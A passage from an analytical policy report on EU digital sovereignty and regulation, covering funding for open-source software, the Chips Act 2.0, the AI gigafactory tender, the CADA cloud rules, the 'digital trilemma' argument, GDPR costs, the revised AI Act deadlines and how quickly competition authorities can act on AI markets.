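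The EU already funds open-source projects, including the language model project OpenEuroLLM and the European Digital Identity Wallet, but has no coherent way to maintain them. Grants usually end soon after launch, but software needs security fixes for as long as anyone uses it. The Commission therefore proposes an Open-Source Maintenance Instrument and a foundation to look after code repositories, and wants open source to be the default in publicly funded research calls. Küsters approves in principle but doubts that the funding will last for the software's whole life. The joint recommendation is to tie funding to maintenance obligations.

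The fund would have about €2 billion over seven years from public and private sources, an amount Küsters and colleagues call thin. That is roughly €286 million a year, or 0.1% of the €264 billion they say is spent on proprietary IT each year.

The comparison makes the fund look somewhat worse than it is. A developer who repairs a shared program repairs it for every user, so maintenance can cost far less than licences. If a developer costs €100,000 a year, the fund would pay for nearly 2,900 of them, a respectable number for maintaining existing code but far too few to replace all the proprietary software European organisations buy. Customers' budgets matter more. If customers moved 1% of their proprietary spending to open-source suppliers, those suppliers would receive €2.6 billion a year, nine times as much as the fund provides.

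CADA would require public bodies to encourage and facilitate the use of open-source software over proprietary products, and would set rules for sharing software written for them. The duty to encourage open-source use falls well short of Küsters's suggestion that the state become an anchor customer for openDesk.

### A chip factory in search of customers

Europe depends almost entirely on American and Asian suppliers for chips below five nanometres, which AI needs. Smaller numbers indicate more advanced manufacturing processes. The Chips Act 2.0 provides for the EU's first open foundry for chips below three nanometres, a factory that would make chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does. Pilot production would start between 2030 and 2033. The proposal would also limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications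 for Digital Markets* (2026).

The first Chips Act, of 2023, does not inspire much confidence. It was meant to double Europe's share of the chip market to 20% by 2030, but the Commission concedes that progress on manufacturing has been "limited". Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) recall in *EuroStack* that Intel delayed a €30 billion factory in Germany because of its finances and market conditions.

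Kullas, who assessed this part, thinks the new focus on demand could give investors the credible signal they need. The Commission wants "Demand Accelerators" to bring chipmakers together with buyers who sign offtake agreements, which are advance promises to buy a certain quantity. A company with such promises can show its lenders where its revenue will come from before it makes any chips. The buyers take on part of the risk, because the chips may arrive late or be worse than TSMC's. Kullas also warns that Europe will have to address its weaknesses in supply. Offtake agreements don't change the fact that building a factory costs more than in East Asia, permits take longer and skilled workers are scarce.

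### Electricity and the seven gigafactories

CADA is supposed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, at a cost of around €200 billion, most of it private. Member states would designate acceleration zones where one basic permit would cover most of what a data centre needs and authorities would have to decide on applications within 12 months. But the permit would not cover connection to the electricity grid.

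Küsters and colleagues consider electricity arguably the biggest practical bottleneck in the package. The Commission expects the installed capacity of data centres to grow from roughly 10 gigawatts to around 35 by 2030. Its energy roadmap proposes agreements between operators, authorities and energy companies so that grid planners know early where new demand will arise. It also includes plans to use AI to run the grid more efficiently and to rate data centres by their use of energy, water and waste heat. Such planning is useful, but the roadmap cannot oblige anyone to build power lines.

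AI gigafactories would be among the largest consumers. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid for seven of them. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that it offered €10 billion in public funding and hoped to attract €20 billion in private investment. Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the AI data centres now running in the EU. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, noted that only about €1 billion was actually committed and that the chips would still be American.

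Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain backed plans for the largest sites, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026). Portugal wants to build at Sines, a deep-water port with undersea cables and plenty of power. *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) puts the public offer at up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, would match. The state would thus be an early customer, but the two contributions together come to less than a tenth of €4.3 billion, the average cost of a site if seven cost €30 billion. Private customers would have to provide most of the revenue.

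By late October nobody had submitted a bid. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is only weak evidence of trouble, because consortia often submit large bids in the last days and the original deadline was still three weeks away. But the extension suggests that companies were struggling to put their plans together. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce had said in September that bureaucracy worried German investors.

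Europe may also lack enough customers for so many chips. Mistral, its leading AI developer, trained its newest model on 4,000 chips, or 4% of what a single gigafactory would have. Supporters can reply, perhaps rightly, that Mistral used so few because it could not get more, and that running models for millions of users also takes a great deal of computing power. But a bank that lends money for a gigafactory will want to see contracts with customers. European operators are also at a price disadvantage, because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites.

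### Should public money buy European?

Küsters and colleagues' advice on chips is hard to reconcile with their advice on cloud services. They want cloud procurement to serve sovereignty only in narrowly defined security-related areas, and they warn that preferences create protected industries, citing solar panels and steel. Yet they see gigafactories as possible anchor customers for European chips, and they argue that the case for investing in new European chip factories will be fragile unless procurement rules contain "binding preferences" for European hardware where it is available and good enough to compete.

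The condition about quality reduces the contradiction but does not remove it. If a European chip is as good as Nvidia's and costs the same, most buyers should consider it without a law. A binding preference matters mainly when the European chip is more expensive, and then the data centre's customers or the taxpayer pay the difference. The best argument for the preference is that buyers are locked in to Nvidia's software, so a purchasing rule could give a newcomer the first customers that an equally good chip alone might not win. That argument is reasonable, but European cloud providers could make it too, and Eckhardt rejects a general preference for them. He says that industrial policy should not override competition policy, particularly when European providers rely on foreign chips and software.

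Timing weakens the proposal further. If the gigafactories open before the foundry starts pilot production, the foundry will have no chips of that class for them to prefer, and a binding rule could help only when operators replace their first machines. International trade law is another obstacle. The Commission justifies its restrictions on cloud purchases by the public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which a government could hardly use to support chip factories for commercial reasons.

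Others would go much further than cep. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, published *The Apply AI Strategy* in October 2025 in response to the strategy of the same name. It asked the Commission to reserve public funding for AI that is European-owned, European-governed and deployed on European infrastructure. The alliance's members would profit from such a rule. Francesca Bria, who led the EuroStack report, wants mandatory "Made-in-Europe" standards and the use of public procurement to build a complete European range of technology, from chips to AI. CEPS in Brussels supported the EuroStack project.

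Bria and colleagues propose investing €300 billion over ten years, yet they agree with cep that full self-sufficiency is neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree about ownership. DIGITAL SME would make European ownership a condition for receiving public money, while cep's test is whether customers can choose, switch and keep sensitive work under domestic law. The American order against Anthropic strengthens the case for European ownership, because a company that answers only to European governments is harder for Washington to switch off. But the same company could still lose its supply of American chips. An ownership rule therefore protects most when the foreign input is a running service, such as a cloud contract, and least when it is hardware.

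The Commission has chosen a weak preference for bids that support European industry. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, CADA would require them to give credit for a bidder's contribution to European industry, including its use of European chips and software. These criteria must remain "ancillary and not decisive". Member states would also aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. This target is closer to Küsters's preference for small suppliers than a nationality rule would be.

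None of this is in force, because CADA is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council of member states have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the sovereignty levels to be among the most disputed points. Even after adoption, governments would have a year for their risk assessments, and public bodies would have up to another year to move. The hospital with the level 1 provider could therefore keep that provider until about two years after the law enters into force.

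## How EU digital rules affect competitiveness and sovereignty

If Parliament and the Council adopt CADA, it will join more than a dozen major digital laws that the EU has passed since 2020. Küsters and Cecilia Emma Sottilotta, a political scientist in Perugia, argue that these laws pursue conflicting goals and that EU politicians rarely admit it. They call the problem a digital trilemma. cep published their paper in January 2025, and the journal *European Policy Analysis* published their article on the same subject in October.

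### A trilemma in a loose sense

In *Comment l'Europe peut-elle s'orienter sur la corde raide de la réglementation ?*, the French version of the paper, Küsters and Sottilotta (2025) name three goals: competitiveness and innovation, security and sovereignty, and fundamental rights such as privacy and free speech. Küsters writes in cep's English summary, *Trade-Offs and Risks in EU Digital Policy*, that these goals are "often in direct conflict with each other".

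The word "trilemma" comes from international economics. Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming showed in the 1960s that a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy at once. If its central bank cuts interest rates below those abroad, investors move money out, which puts downward pressure on the currency. The bank must then abandon the fixed rate, restrict capital movements or raise interest rates again.

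Digital policy has no such mechanism, as Küsters and Sottilotta concede. They use "trilemma" as a heuristic and write that a triangle with several two-way trade-offs would be more exact. Some measures serve two goals at once. Storing Europeans' data in the EU, for example, can protect both privacy and sovereignty. They conclude that the EU cannot maximise all three goals without compromise, which is true, but the same could be said of two goals. The triangle is more useful as a checklist for finding the drawbacks of a proposed law. ECFR's *Innovate, protect, and influence* had already described a similar trilemma in 2024, between promoting innovation, regulating technology and protecting industry from supply disruptions.

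Küsters and Sottilotta apply the triangle to six areas, relying mostly on other researchers' studies.

| Area | Main conflict | Suggested help from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Privacy against innovation | Agreements on data transfers |
| Online platforms | Safety against free speech, and both against compliance costs | Lessons from other democracies, such as Australia on age checks |
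| Cybersecurity | Security against cheap foreign equipment | Joint research with Israel, Singapore, Japan and South Korea |
| AI | Ethical standards against competitiveness | Common standards through the G7 and OECD |
| Chips and computing | Autonomy against efficient use of money | Partnerships with firms such as TSMC |
| Competition policy | Consumer welfare against wider public interests | A working group of competition authorities |

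They also compiled their own data on chips by adding up the investments that companies announced between 2021 and 2023. Europe attracted about $100 billion, including some $70 billion for Germany, and the United States attracted more than $350 billion. They infer that national subsidies distort the EU's single market. They used the top figure wherever a company gave a range, and some companies have since changed their plans, including Intel in Germany, so the totals are probably too high.

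### What privacy rules cost

The best-documented case among EU digital rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for every use of personal data, keep assessing the risks and build privacy into their products from the start. These obligations are open to interpretation, so some cautious companies do more than the law requires.

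Mert Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms responded to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by storing 26% less data and processing 15% less than comparable American firms, equivalent to the effect of a 20% rise in the cost of data. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied companies in 61 countries and found that those exposed to the EU market lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology firms lost almost twice as much, while large ones were largely unaffected. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and found that the market for web technology became more concentrated. While protecting privacy, the GDPR may therefore also have strengthened the American companies on which Europe depends and somewhat weakened European sovereignty.

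These studies measure the costs of the GDPR but put no value on the privacy that people gained. They also count some effects that the legislature wanted as costs, such as a shop storing less data because it deletes customer data it doesn't need.

Küsters and Sottilotta recommend clearer procedures for sending data abroad and more regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision. They are most hopeful about international cooperation. The EU recognises the data protection of countries such as Japan and South Korea as adequate, so companies can send personal data there freely, and one study found that digital trade with recognised countries rose by 6–14%. But a German start-up whose customers are all in Germany gains little from such recognition and needs simpler rules at home.

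### The AI Act and its deadlines

Before the AI Act took effect, Küsters (2024) argued in *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It*, dated 7 May, that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and long-term plans. He wanted the EU to work more like a software developer, testing a rule with companies for a short, fixed period, measuring its costs and benefits, and then revising it. He also doubted that the EU could enforce the rules it had passed. The new AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was to start with €46.5 million, less than half of what Britain planned to spend on its AI officials.

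In a September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Küsters and Ben Waber advised small and medium-sized firms on how to prepare for the AI Act and said that smaller firms in particular would struggle with documentation and audits. A CEPS study that Küsters and Sottilotta cite estimates that a quality management system for a high-risk AI product could cost a smaller firm €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The setup cost would be 4–7% of annual revenue for a firm with €5 million in revenue, but less than 0.1% for a firm with €500 million. However, CEPS expected only 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and its researchers complained that others had exaggerated their results.

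The Commission responded to such worries with the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems until technical standards and guidelines were ready. Most of these duties had been due in August 2026; the latest possible dates would now be December 2027 and August 2028. Küsters and Kullas warned in January 2026 that this created new uncertainty, because nobody knew when the standards bodies would finish and member states could still add their own requirements. The warning is consistent with Küsters's earlier call for rules that change with the technology, since a firm can plan around a trial with a fixed end but not around a deadline that depends on a committee's progress.

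Members of the European Parliament made the same objection. In March they voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates, to ensure "predictability and legal certainty", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The main deadlines are now as follows.

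| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on AI practices with unacceptable risks | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking, for systems on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
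| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The marking dates come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) and the high-risk dates from Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It lets companies process sensitive personal data in some cases to detect bias and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A separate Omnibus proposal to amend the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws still had to go through the legislative process as of July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

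The fixed dates address Küsters and Kullas's main complaint. Small firms with stand-alone high-risk systems gain 16 months, but the delay doesn't reduce their documentation costs. If the standards are late again, these firms will have to comply without them.

### Too many laws, or laws that conflict?

Alongside the Omnibus, the Commission launched the Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The public consultation closed on 11 March 2026 (data.europa.eu, *EU Digital Omnibus update*). Two weeks later, *A Comment on the EU Digital Fitness Check* (Küsters, Eckhardt and Vöpel, 2026) argued that the Commission should not measure the regulatory burden by counting laws or obligations. In their view, companies suffer more from ambiguous definitions, contradictory duties and concepts borrowed from neighbouring fields of law.

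Cyberattack reporting is one example of overlapping EU rules, since a company may have to report the same attack under several laws. The Commission wants to create a single entry point for these reports, but each law would keep its own conditions, so companies would be spared little more than finding the right office. The Centre for European Reform (CER) cites an estimate by the business association Digital Europe that cybersecurity compliance costs companies at least €60 billion a year. Digital Europe's members bear these costs and have an interest in a high figure, and overlapping rules account for only part of it.

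Küsters and colleagues support their claim with examples but do not measure how much of the burden comes from conflicts. The number of laws also matters to their argument, because each new law can conflict with every existing one. Twelve laws can conflict in 66 pairs, and a thirteenth adds 12 more. But they are right that repealing an old law for every new one would not help if the remaining laws still contradicted each other. CERRE, a think tank on regulation, reaches a similar diagnosis in *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026). It says legislators often fail to settle conflicts between policy goals, so the authorities have to manage them during enforcement.

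The clearest conflict in the comment is between the DMA and cybersecurity. The DMA requires the largest platforms to open technical interfaces to other companies. For example, if a phone maker has to let rival watches, not just its own, show messages that arrive on its phones, buyers have more choice, but private messages then pass through another company's software, which may be easier to break into. Meanwhile, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to design secure products.

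The DMA allows a platform to take necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system. But someone must decide what is necessary, and the platform has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Eckhardt wants regulators to weigh competition against security openly and in advance. That seems sensible, though the comment says the conflict has already arisen in enforcement cases without naming any of them.

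### Liability, enforcement and a fresh look at old laws

Küsters and colleagues set four priorities for the Fitness Check, beginning with liability. If an AI agent orders the wrong parts for a factory, the fault may lie with the developer of the model, the firm that built the agent or the factory that used it. Küsters and colleagues apply Walter Eucken's principle that whoever makes a decision and profits from it should also bear the risk. Under this principle, a developer could not keep the profits and pass every loss to customers, but it does not determine how to divide a loss among three companies that all profited.

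Küsters and colleagues want an independent European Digital Enforcement Authority, initially to enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The Commission alone enforces the DMA and also conducts trade and industrial policy, so an American government can treat a fine against Apple as a move in a trade dispute. They cite the European Central Bank as proof that Europe can create lasting independent authorities. The Omnibus instead strengthened the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

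The central bank has a fairly narrow task, whereas a digital authority would have to weigh competition against security and safety against free speech. Küsters and colleagues themselves say that such decisions need political guidance and accountability. The trilemma paper discusses a proposal by Martijn Snoep, the head of the Dutch competition regulator, to let a minister overrule the authority when another public interest is at stake. Küsters and Sottilotta would require the minister to follow clear criteria and justify the decision publicly.

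In the comment's third proposal, Küsters calls for the Commission to use generative AI to compare whole laws across the EU's languages. The software would look for conflicting duties and for terms whose meaning shifts from one law to another, in both existing laws and new proposals. The proposal is close to his academic work, in which he counted words in competition rulings. A language model can do much of this reading cheaply, but lawyers would have to check the results because legislators sometimes define a term differently on purpose.

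Finally, Küsters and colleagues want to reconsider some laws altogether. They see no evidence of the widespread market failure that would justify the Data Act's obligations to share data from connected products, and they think voluntary arrangements might work better. But the Data Act also makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers. Since cep defines sovereignty partly as the ability to switch, a reform that also removed those rules would undermine the sovereignty it is meant to strengthen.

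### Can competition authorities keep up with AI?

Antitrust cases usually take three to five years, and the Commission's in-depth merger reviews averaged more than 22 months in 2024. Küsters and Kullas's forecast that OpenAI would keep its lead went out of date in about the same time. They fear that an authority this slow will either investigate a market that no longer exists or act after a monopoly is secure.

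Küsters and Kullas propose, only in outline, that the Commission's competition department run a largely automated assessment of AI markets every month. It could also review partnerships between AI companies faster and presume that very expensive ones amount to mergers. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models would undergo a yearly check of market concentration, and a bad result would automatically authorize the department to open a sector inquiry.

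They cite a public dashboard by Longpre and colleagues, which tracks downloads of open models, as evidence that monthly assessments are feasible. But closed models can't be downloaded and account for most of the usage on OpenRouter, so the dashboard covers the part of the market that least needs monitoring. To monitor the rest of the market, the Commission would need data that companies keep secret, such as the terms on which they rent chips.

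Hayek's argument that officials cannot foresee where a market is going also weighs against these proposals. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is an example. Britain's competition authority closed its inquiry in March 2025 after finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. By the end of the year, OpenAI had signed its large contract with Oracle, and Microsoft had begun offering Anthropic's models to its business customers. An authority that had presumed a merger and imposed conditions would have been regulating a relationship that was already loosening.

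Küsters and Kullas reply that competition between models depends on scarce inputs, which fewer and fewer companies control. The next generation of models may need data centres that draw a gigawatt of power, which few companies can afford. Once those few control the supply, remedies will come too late. This is a good reason to look quickly at deals that reserve scarce chips or electricity for one developer, but not to treat every expensive AI partnership as a merger. Monthly monitoring is easier to defend, because officials can watch a market without predicting where it will go.

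The Commission has become faster at opening cases. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta for barring rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's business tools, and five days later it opened a case about Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Both cases concern companies that already control a large platform, so the Commission can judge their conduct without guessing who will lead in AI.

### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

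Improving the EU's digital rules will help Europe catch up only as far as those rules have held it back. Raluca Csernatoni of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure matter more than regulation. Draghi reports that American AI start-ups receive ten times as much funding as European ones, which supports her view. So does European providers' small share of their home cloud market.

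The order of events also supports her view. Europe missed the first internet boom long before the GDPR, and the AI Act was still a draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Its main duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. Expectations of strict rules can hardly explain a gap that opened decades earlier, though they may have deterred some investors. The GDPR also binds American companies with European customers. The 8% fall in profits that Frey and Presidente found was an average for all firms exposed to the EU market, wherever they were based.

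Economists at ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, put more of the blame on regulation. Martina Ferracane, Janez Kren and ECIPE's Erik van der Marel found that strict data rules reduce the performance of firms that depend on data, especially in services. The GDPR studies are consistent with this, as is research on French labour law by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who estimate that rules that take effect at 50 employees reduce innovation by about 5.4%, partly because firms just below the threshold avoid growing.

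The evidence is less clear about which kind of innovation suffers. French firms gave up small improvements and kept their more radical projects, whereas Knut Blind and colleagues found that German firms shifted from radical innovation to small improvements after the GDPR. Together, these studies make a convincing case that regulation imposes costs and that small firms bear a disproportionate share of them, but they do not show that these costs explain most of the gap between Europe and the United States.

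The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. ECIPE (2025) calls for a plan that covers trade, research and investment as well as a supportive regulatory environment. Regulation is also partly responsible for dividing markets. A start-up will find it harder to expand if countries interpret the same EU law differently, and CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) also describes this as a barrier to growth across Europe. Csernatoni and ECIPE could both welcome a single interpretation, which cep also wants from its enforcement authority.

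Abolishing protections is more contentious. Bruegel criticises the Commission for cutting rules without rigorously analysing the effects or being open enough about who would lose. For example, a bank that no longer has to document how its AI assesses borrowers saves money, but a wrongly rejected customer may find it harder to prove the mistake.
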